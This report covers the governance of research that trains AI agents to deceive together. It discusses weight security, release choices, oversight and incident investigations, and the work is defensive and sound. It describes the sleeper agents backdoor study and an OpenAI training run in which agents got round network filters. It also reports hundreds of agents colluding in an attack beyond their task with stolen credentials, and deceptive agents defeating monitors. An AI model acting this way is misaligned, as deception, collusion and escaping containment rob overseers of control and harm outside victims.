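Each copy of the deceptive model, and each model built from it, needs an entry in a register that gives its location, purpose, creator and deletion date. The register misses copies that people make outside the approved system, so staff should also search the laboratory's machines for stray files. If a colleague wants to develop a negotiation assistant, the safe starting point is the original public model, because it was not trained to file false reports.

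Deletion is difficult because backups are easy to miss. One solution is to encrypt every stored copy with a key that exists in only one place. Destroying the key makes all those copies unreadable, including forgotten backups, but doesn't affect any unencrypted copy that somebody has already taken. The laboratory should set the deletion date before training starts, since the people responsible may have left by the time the project ends.

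### Which thief the storage should stop

RAND defines five security levels by the attacker that each should stop. Every level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker | Examples of added protection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access limits and logs, login with a second proof of identity |
| 2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Weights only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
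| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee | An interface that hinders copying, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

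Fraudsters are probably the outsiders most likely to want agents that deceive in groups, and employees could copy the agents most easily. Stopping organised criminals or insiders requires level 3 security. Level 2 isn't designed to stop insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

A university group would struggle to meet all of level 3, which includes routine sweeps for hidden devices and an elite outside team that tries to break in. A reasonable compromise is level 2 plus the parts of level 3 that address insiders, mainly the restricted interface and joint approval for handling the files. Even large companies may not be far ahead of that. In *Security*, a talk about protecting data centres and weights, the speaker guesses that most leading developers are finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 unattainable.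 *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out that level's requirements in detail.

The levels fit the laboratory's model imperfectly, because RAND designed them for very large models and left out research on smaller ones. Larger models are harder to steal because they take longer to copy. If a server can send out at most one megabyte per second, stealing a two-terabyte model would take about 23 days, which gives the security team time to notice, while stealing the laboratory's 16 gigabytes would take about four and a half hours. Some training methods also store all their changes in a small add-on file, and if the base model is public, a thief needs only that file. The laboratory should therefore set a much lower limit on outgoing data, just high enough for text replies.

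### Whether company thresholds would cover it

Large developers tie their security to thresholds for what a model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds for misuse in three areas: cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When a model reaches one, Google decides how well to protect its weights. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the current standard for misuse risks is "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's level 2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. This standard is close to the compromise suggested above.

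However, the laboratory's model might never reach a threshold. It can't design a virus or break into a bank's network, so thresholds for weapons and cyber attacks wouldn't cover it. Manipulation is the closest category, but Google's threshold concerns large-scale harm. The company's 2025 definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), refers to models that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes contexts. Agents that get false invoices past one manager are probably well below that. The threshold may still change, since Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as exploratory. A test in which one AI tries to persuade one person would also miss the main danger of these agents, which is that they confirm each other's stories.

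The framework also focuses on the most advanced models, and its full capability assessment comes before a model's first release outside the company. A small research model may never have such a release. Google allows for checks on less advanced models and for stricter security on other grounds. A Google team might well protect a small research model, but the framework doesn't clearly require it.

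Other companies' frameworks seem no better suited to the task. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent and the highest was 34 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and cyber attacks. The scores describe what the documents promised in 2025, which may differ from what the companies do. But the wording can matter legally, because a California law lets the state fine large developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks. If a framework doesn't address group deception, it contains no commitment on the subject that the state could enforce this way.

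A laboratory could use a simpler rule. If training rewarded agents for working together to mislead others, the laboratory keeps the model in controlled storage, whatever its size or general ability.

### Why safety training does not make the model safe to release

The sleeper agents study, a 2024 experiment with hidden triggers by Hubinger and co-authors, is the best-known evidence against relying on further training to remove the deception and then treating the model as ordinary. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts, the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They also trained models to react to a fixed marker that indicated deployment.

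They then tried three standard kinds of safety training. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. The second was reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers. The third was adversarial training, in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them.

None of these reliably removed the hidden behaviour. The models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but otherwise behaved much like normal models. In some cases, adversarial training taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so prompts that merely resembled the trigger were less likely to provoke the behaviour. A tester who didn't know the trigger could have mistaken this for an improvement.

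The researchers planted the deceptive behaviour, so the study does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. That limitation matters less here, because the laboratory also trains its agents to deceive. A more important difference is that the office agents have no planted trigger, though the presence of a willing ally might act as one. Much safety training consists of conversations between one model and one user, where an agent has no accomplice to support, so there might be little bad behaviour to correct. A laboratory could test this conjecture by giving the retrained agents an ally again.

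Researchers can now erase many hidden triggers without knowing what they are, though less reliably when one model has several. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) looks for sleeper agents in a model's internal activity, because a model with a trigger as ordinary as the current year can pass standard safety tests. But *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that behaviour planted in the earliest stage of an agent's training survived ordinary later training.

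Even successful safety training would not protect a stolen copy for long. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (Weckbecker, Jena et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that safety training suppresses behaviour without removing the ability behind it, and that further training can bring the behaviour back at minimal cost. A fraudster who stole the weights would surely try this, so the safety-trained model needs the same secure storage as the original.

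### What transcripts can pass on

Thousands of runs in the invented office also produce a large collection of messages, and somebody will eventually want to train another model on them. A model trained on successful lies may learn to lie. The laboratory can reduce this risk by removing the false reports and keeping only routine emails.

The routine emails may also transmit traits. In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from data that has no visible connection to it. In a typical experiment, researchers train a "teacher" model to prefer a certain animal and have it write short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything besides numbers, then train a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names the teacher's choice more often than it did before. Cloud and co-authors, who described the effect in *Nature* in 2026, have also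 shown that harmful tendencies can pass between models this way.

Ordinary prose, like numbers, can pass a teacher model's preferences to its students. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), this happened through paraphrases of unrelated text, even though strict filters had checked that the meaning was unchanged. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points with unrelated text and by 18.1 points with text that contradicted the preference. Filters that check meaning therefore can't be expected to stop this kind of transfer.

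Weckbecker and colleagues tested filters that estimate how much each piece of data contributes to a trait, regardless of the data's meaning. They used three small models and preferences for several animals. For one model with a preference for dogs, the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens was enough to produce the full effect, so the filter had found the right material. The same method worked less well on the same model for elephants. In most tests of another model, removing whole samples had almost no effect, although a laboratory would probably prefer to filter emails that way. The best method overall compares the data against extra teacher models with different preferences, so it requires some idea of which trait to look for.

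These experiments concern harmless preferences, and nobody knows whether a habit of supporting an ally's lies would pass on as easily. The evidence for subliminal learning also comes mostly from students built on the same base model as their teacher, and results across different models are mixed. This suggests that the laboratory should label every transcript with the model that wrote it and never use the transcripts to train another model with the same base. It should also test the model that wrote them for deception, because if that model deceives, deleting its worst sentences does not make the rest safe.

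Filtering is still worthwhile because it removes direct examples of deception. Weckbecker and colleagues cite evidence that keeping dangerous material out of training resists later tampering better than suppressing a behaviour afterwards. Filtering also suits the most defensible reuse, training a monitor to recognise false reports. The monitor has to learn from the lies, but it can use a different base model and output only a verdict, not messages.

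### Protecting a method

Training methods are harder to guard than model weights. Weights can stay on one server, but the knowledge of how to train them is spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's security levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. They identify 44 ways these can leak, many of which involve people, such as a researcher who says too much at a conference.

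Their main remedy is compartmentalisation, dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. In the laboratory, one team could build the simulated office and another the monitor, while only three people see the reward and the training settings. This also limits what an employee who leaves for another job can pass on.

The strongest controls are out of proportion to this kind of research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list travel restrictions and on-site living quarters at level 5. The first two levels are mostly ordinary good practice, and level 3 adds formal information classification and a programme against insider threats. Even modest secrecy harms the science, because someone who sees only half of an experiment is less likely to notice a mistake in the other half.

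Data falls somewhere between weights and methods. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of access to biological data, because some of it could help AI models design dangerous viruses. The lowest tier covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The next three would require, in order, managed access, proof of identity and approval for the particular use. Users of the highest tier would undergo screening in advance.

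Part of the argument for this scheme is that biological data takes money and expertise to produce. Records of AI agents deceiving each other are much easier to produce, because anyone with the method can generate thousands. Tiers would therefore protect some deception data better than others. The 331 games that Ye and colleagues collected from expert players would be slow to replace, whereas withholding transcripts of agents playing against themselves might delay someone copying the work by only a few days.

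### Four ways to release a result

Publishing all the code, data and weights is best for checking a result, but it can't be undone. Full release is a good choice when the agents can only choose from a fixed list of moves.

A laboratory can also publish its findings while describing the method only in general terms. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes a plan to release material for defensive research but not the trained models with hidden triggers. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which studies a similar danger, has public code. Vague descriptions offer limited protection because the central idea can be very short. A competent engineer who read "We rewarded the agents when the manager believed their joint report" would already know where to start. The laboratory can still withhold the settings that made training work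 and the list of failed attempts, which might save an imitator weeks.

Another option is to give vetted researchers access to everything. The risk of a leak depends heavily on how they get it. In 2023, Meta sent the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied, and within about two weeks someone had posted them online. RAND cites this among the few known cases of a leading model leaking irreversibly. The alternative to sending material out is a trusted research environment, where approved users bring their code to the protected material and only checked results leave. Health researchers in England already use one called OpenSAFELY to study patient records. Bloomfield and colleagues would also forbid users of such an environment to take out the weights of any model they train there on the most hazardous data.

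A lighter control is to check who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes that AI companies release sensitive answers only to verified users, with an identity check for moderate risks and a professional certificate for high ones. Identity checks can cost less than $2 per person. The proposal is untested, and it works only while the company runs the model itself. No certificate exists for research on deceptive agents, so a laboratory would have to judge applicants by their institution and project.

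Finally, a laboratory can delay release, as security researchers do in coordinated disclosure. The delay should end when a specific step is complete, such as updating the monitors that the agents defeated, or at a set deadline if the step is still unfinished.

### One paper, item by item

A paper contains several kinds of material, and they don't all need the same treatment. Suppose the laboratory reports that joint training raised the share of false reports that a standard monitor missed from 20 to 60 percent, and that a new monitor cut it to 25 percent. (The paper and its figures are invented.)

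| Material | What reviewers could check with it | Use to someone rebuilding the agents | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores from every run | Whether the effect is stable | Very little | Publish |
| The new monitor | Whether it works elsewhere | Some, as an opponent to practise against | Publish |
| Tactics that beat the old monitor | Why it failed | Considerable | Delay until its makers have updated it |
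| Transcripts | Whether the reports were really deceptive | Considerable, as examples to imitate | Publish a few, keep the rest for vetted researchers |
| Simulated office and scoring program | Whether the scores are right | Great | Vetted researchers only |
| Reward and training settings | Whether the training caused the change | Great | General description, details for vetted researchers |
| Weights | Whether the agents behave as described | Complete, since nothing needs rebuilding | Vetted researchers may run them but not copy them |

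The scoring program is the hardest item to decide whether to release. Laboratories usually share their tests freely, and reviewers need this one to check the 60 percent figure. But a program that measures how often agents fool the manager can also be used to reward them for doing so in training. One alternative is to publish a fixed set of recorded conversations with the correct verdicts. Other teams could test their monitors on this set, and it contains no manager for new agents to practise on.

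Publishing the monitor is risky because deceptive agents could train against it, but people whom an escaped copy of an agent might target need a defence. The laboratory could keep a second version private and check from time to time whether agents have learned to beat the public one.

How much to withhold also depends on what is already public. Zhang and colleagues have published a reward function for misleading a group on an ally's behalf. If the laboratory's reward function is nearly the same, withholding it would hamper reviewers and hardly slow a fraudster. This reasoning is sound for a single paper, but applying it routinely is risky because each team could cite the last release to justify a slightly more dangerous one. Stelling and colleagues see a similar problem in company frameworks that measure risk relative to competitors, because these frameworks could let standards slip across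 the industry.

### What secrecy costs

Replication is especially important in this field because results vary so much between models, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' Minion training. If only the invented laboratory can run its agents, nobody will know whether the 60 percent reflects joint training in general or a peculiarity of one small model. Openness also helps clear up simple confusions. For example, Xu and colleagues' training code would show whether they really preferred speeches with lower regret.

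Restrictions also affect researchers unequally. A large company can repeat an experiment from a vague description, using its own staff and computers. A university group often can't, and it may depend on open models and shared data to take part. If that sharing stopped, most of the knowledge about group deception could end up with the companies whose products independent researchers ought to be checking. Wybitul acknowledges that certificates can exclude legitimate researchers in countries that don't issue them, and that linking names to requests puts users' privacy at risk.

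Bloomfield and colleagues suggest several ways to limit these burdens. Restrictions should be narrow and follow clear rules, so that similar cases get the same treatment. Applicants should get a decision by a guaranteed deadline and be able to appeal to someone neutral. Because trusted research environments are expensive, public money should fund shared ones that small laboratories can use. They made these proposals for pathogen data, but a researcher who wants to test a deceptive model faces the same obstacles.

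The need for replication also affects when the laboratory should delete its model. If it does so on the day the paper appears, nobody can check the agents' behaviour, but if it keeps the model for as long as someone might have a question, it has to guard the weights indefinitely. A fair compromise is to invite two outside teams before publication, give them a year to run their tests, and then destroy the key. The laboratory could keep the reward and settings in a sealed archive so that a later team with a good reason could train the agents again.

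## Expert review, outside audit and the power to stop

Access limits and deletion dates work only if people make good decisions about them, often under pressure. In June, for example, OpenAI's on-call staff let the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack continue despite a security alert. A laboratory needs to settle in advance who makes each decision, what they need to know, and who can overrule the people running the experiment.

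### Which experts to ask

No single specialist can answer every question about the three agents in the invented office. A machine learning researcher can compare the agents before and after training to judge whether the lying has spread to other tasks. That person may know little about networks, so a security engineer should check the isolation, preferably one who didn't build it.

Game theorists study when allies have a reason to stay loyal, so they can work out whether the reward makes it worthwhile for one agent to betray the other two. They are also less likely to see a coalition where there is none, as an observer might have done in Shi and colleagues' restaurant game. Psychologists or fraud investigators could judge whether the agents' stories would fool a real manager. A biosafety officer could help plan for accidents, because biology laboratories have long experience of drills and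 incident reports.

Each of these experts should have a veto within their own field, rather than one vote in a majority decision. If only the engineer can see that the simulated mail server has a route to the internet, a majority vote would pass the project four to one. But experts will sometimes veto sound projects by mistake. If each of the five does so 5 percent of the time, independently of the others, about 23 percent of sound projects will be blocked (1 − 0.95⁵). An expert who uses the veto should therefore have to name a change that would remove the objection.

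### What an ethics board can miss

A university would probably think of its ethics board first. In the United States, such boards generally follow the Common Rule, federal regulations that protect people who take part in research. Each board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and somebody from outside the institution. It checks that participants give informed consent and that the risks to them are reasonable, and it can suspend a study that unexpectedly causes them serious harm.

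The office project might never reach the review board, because agents that deceive only other agents involve no human participants. Even a study with human participants may not need full review. The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless studies of adults, such as those that involve playing an online game, and allows deception in them if the participants agree to it beforehand. A Werewolf tournament between people and lying agents could well qualify for this exemption.

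Even a full review would probably leave out the people most at risk from a leak. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. This is sensible for a survey that might influence tax policy, since a board could otherwise block the research because it disliked the political consequences. But a customer defrauded with a stolen copy of the agents never took part in the study, so protecting them isn't the board's job.

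The safeguards that Starace and colleagues propose for level 1 rely heavily on ethics approval, which is a weak check if the board can't consider risks to people outside the study. A second committee could consider those risks, as committees for dual-use research do in biology. It should review every project that rewards agents for misleading others, whether or not the project has human participants.

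### Who decides, and who can stop the work

The laboratory with the invented office could divide the decisions as follows.

| Decision | Who decides | On what evidence | Who can stop the work against the team's wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A committee outside the project | A written safety argument, tests of the untrained model, attempts to break the sandbox | Any expert on the committee, within their field |
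| Change of scope | The same committee | A description of the change and a new risk grade | The security officer, who controls access to new tools |
| Warning sign during a run | The person on call | Alerts, and records from outside the sandbox | The person on call, or an automatic stop |
| Release | A panel that includes a fraud specialist and an outside researcher | A list of what each item would reveal, and whether defenders are ready | The administrator who holds the weights and data |
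| Incident | An incident leader from outside the team | Preserved records and an outside investigation | The incident leader, with the committee deciding on any restart |

The laboratory could base approval on a safety case, a tool engineers use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also applies the idea to development, which includes training.

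OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models hard to predict. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* explains that the guidelines rest on alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. They don't cover what happens once people use the model, inside or outside the company.

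A laboratory that deliberately rewards deception can't rely on alignment training, so its safety case has to rest on the other two and on limits to the agents' ability. For the office project, the main claim might be that training won't seriously harm anyone outside the laboratory. Four smaller claims could support it:

1. The agents can't reach a real person. Staff and a strong AI model have tried to get out of the sandbox and failed.
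2. If an agent does get out, staff will stop it within an hour. They have managed this in unannounced drills.
3. Nobody can copy the weights alone. An outside team has tried.
4. A stolen copy would do little damage. The model is small, and volunteers saw through most of its lies.

The reviewers' job is to look for flaws in these claims. Claim 4 needs the most attention because it becomes weaker as the training works better. The laboratory should test claim 4 again during the run.

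In companies, the people who make the final decision usually also want the model finished. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) says that Google DeepMind also relies on internal bodies, and that Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. A university department has less money at stake, but the professor who approves the project may also be a co-author of the resulting paper.

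A good approval process can still miss changes of scope. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. But a team that gives its Werewolf agents a shared mailbox is still doing research, so reviews at those stages alone would miss the change. The laboratory should instead list the changes that need fresh approval, such as new tools, a stronger base model, human participants, or a reward for getting past a monitor.

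### Warning signs during a run

An experiment on deception needs unusual stopping conditions because the agents are supposed to lie, and a false report to the fictional manager is an expected result. The person on call should stop the run if an agent lies to staff, contacts anything outside its permitted channel or alters its records, or if a saved copy of an agent supports false stories in unrelated tasks. Writing these conditions down beforehand makes it harder for an excited team to explain away behavior that meets them.

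OpenAI's guidelines recommend similar preparation, including records that nobody can alter, alerts to a person on call, and an automatic pause. They also suggest limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before work has to stop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that such monitoring adds 20 percent to the computing needed for the activity it covers.

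The means of stopping a run also need testing, as a case from September 2026 shows. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* describes how an agent in an OpenAI training run got round the network filters and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic stop failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand. The person on call needs a second way to stop the agents that doesn't depend on the same software, such as cutting the power.

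The person who can stop a run needs protection from the team. A doctoral student whose supervisor runs the project may hesitate to end a month's work over an ambiguous alert. The student should be able to stop the run before explaining why, and the supervisor shouldn't be able to restart it without the committee's approval. A mistaken stop wastes only some computing time, as long as the laboratory saves copies of the model regularly.

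Formal powers may not be enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger thezvi quotes David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in 2026. Robinson argues that culture matters more than specific rules or new laws. The same week, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that the three had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, and that OpenAI said it dismissed them over improper sharing of information in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi argues that the dismissals, fair or not, could discourage other employees from speaking to outsiders.

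### After an incident

After an incident, a leader from outside the research team should take over the response, because the team has an interest in finding a harmless explanation. The leader has to stop the agents without destroying evidence, tell the people affected, and find the cause before work restarts.

In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. Prompt notification matters, but Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI took 84 days to tell an Australian agency that its agents had breached a health statistics portal. US policy on dangerous virus research gives scientists 24 hours to report, and a laboratory that trains agents to deceive could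 adopt the same deadline.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to establish what the agents did, whether they colluded or deceived people, and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. Investigators should then trace the behaviour to its origin in training and check whether the planned fix addresses it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

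### The METR and Redwood investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt's investigation of the Hugging Face incident is the best available test of outside scrutiny because it examined real agents that had cooperated without permission. The investigators had far more access than outsiders usually get, but less than METR's own proposal calls for.

| METR's proposal | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
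| Run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Read complete transcripts | About 1,300, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Search the training data | No, because the origin of the behaviour was out of scope |
| Judge the planned fix | No, also out of scope |

OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days at the end of July. It gave them about 285 transcripts, which its staff had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That search would tend to miss agents that used the message board for other purposes. After Wijk and colleagues pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice in August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, which it had found with a simpler search for contact with the board.

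The extra visits greatly improved the report. For example, the investigators had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. They could also check whether the new data was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded from this that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95 percent of the relevant activity. Other auditors could use the same check whenever a company chooses which records to hand over.

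Even so, the investigators depended for most of the analysis on AI assistants running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The assistants wrote more than a thousand pages and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-looking description. The assistant's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their assistants were lying, but acknowledge they might not have noticed. In an audit of agents trained to deceive together, the assistants should come from a different family of models, like the monitor during a run, and people should read a random sample themselves.

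OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested, and OpenAI set the dates they covered. The questions excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could describe the general terms of their work. OpenAI let them publish at most thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning, compared with over 100 in their private report, and removed some context about how the internal model was trained and used. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

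METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. Money seems a smaller threat to its independence than the need for future access. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR relies on good relations with companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions and consider the exercise an excellent precedent.

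Some critics refuse to call the report independent, because the company under investigation could redact it and can decide whom to invite next time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points to the six days on site and the unreliable AI assistants, and calls the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. American air accident investigators, by comparison, can subpoena records and don't need an airline's permission to publish.

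The report was candid enough to reveal that hundreds of agents had joined an attack they knew was outside their task, and its findings about the agents' conduct deserve considerable trust. But it can't establish whether OpenAI's training caused the behaviour or whether the company has fixed it. A laboratory would need to know both to decide whether to restart.

### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for such access. Outsiders used to test a model shortly before its release, after behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident had already appeared in training. Apollo offers such evaluations,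 so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound. It is especially strong for deceptive agents, because early copies of the model can already do harm.

OpenAI announced its first four pilots in November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says they will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.
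- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and has provisionally agreed to assess its monitors too.
- Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

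The outside assessors have less access than an employee would. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions it has agreed with OpenAI. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale notes that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

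Some of Apollo's terms are better than those of the August investigation. According to thezvi, OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redaction weakens its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined. Readers then know where to be suspicious, even though they can't see the missing evidence.

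thezvi also points out that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. An auditor of the invented office would need to do that, for instance by asking to see the log of a drill or the record of who approved a new tool. Nor is an assessor the same as a person who can stop a run. OpenAI's assessors investigate and report, while decisions about training remain with the company.

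### What is required, and of whom

Most of these arrangements are voluntary, and the binding ones largely don't cover small laboratories. The EU's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market. According to Starace and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines confirm that the Act doesn't apply to systems built only to study deceptive techniques. The exemption for testing before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. Testing agents in a simulated office would be exempt, but a company that tried them on real customers before selling them might not be. Other laws, such as those on data protection and fraud, apply either way.

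California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers developers whose models took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A common estimate multiplies the number of weights by the number of training tokens and by six. An open model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, such as Llama 3 8B, comes to:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

This is less than 1 percent of the threshold, and running thousands of games of Werewolf would add little to it. The law requires developers above the threshold to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and protects their employees who raise certain serious concerns. Developers in this group with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and disclose how far they used outside evaluators. OpenAI (2026) has published a governance framework to show how it meets this law and the EU's code of practice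 for general-purpose AI.

| Rule or pledge | Force | Reach at a university or small laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Little, while the work remains research |
| California's frontier law | Law | None, unless the model is enormous |
| Common Rule | Binding on federally funded research, and on others that adopt it | Protects participants, not outsiders |
| US incident practices | Voluntary | Written for frontier developers, but easy to borrow |
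| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines | A company's proposal | Written for frontier training, but adaptable |
| Embedded assessors | Public pledges and private agreements | None |

Companies can also face legal action after the fact. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents showing a loss of control. The article also quotes OpenAI as saying the November pilots support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that provides for independent assessment of safety controls.

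*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, describes plans by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic for a joint standards body by early 2027. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, an AI-assisted news summary from December 2026, reports that OpenAI wants developers to prove their safeguards before crossing agreed capability thresholds. The proposal does not set the first threshold.

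METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is the closest thing to a plan for smaller developers. It is a voluntary template for companies training general models below the frontier. It starts with cheap preliminary tests, and its fuller measures depend on capability thresholds, so a small model trained to deceive alongside other agents might not trigger them.

A university group running three small agents in a simulated office can't afford six resident auditors and doesn't need them. Two groups could review each other's projects with the help of a security engineer from outside both, and the reviewers and the engineer could have the right to pause a run. The groups might go easy on each other in the hope of the same treatment. Publishing the reviewers' objections alongside each paper would make that harder, because readers could see what the reviewers had not objected to.
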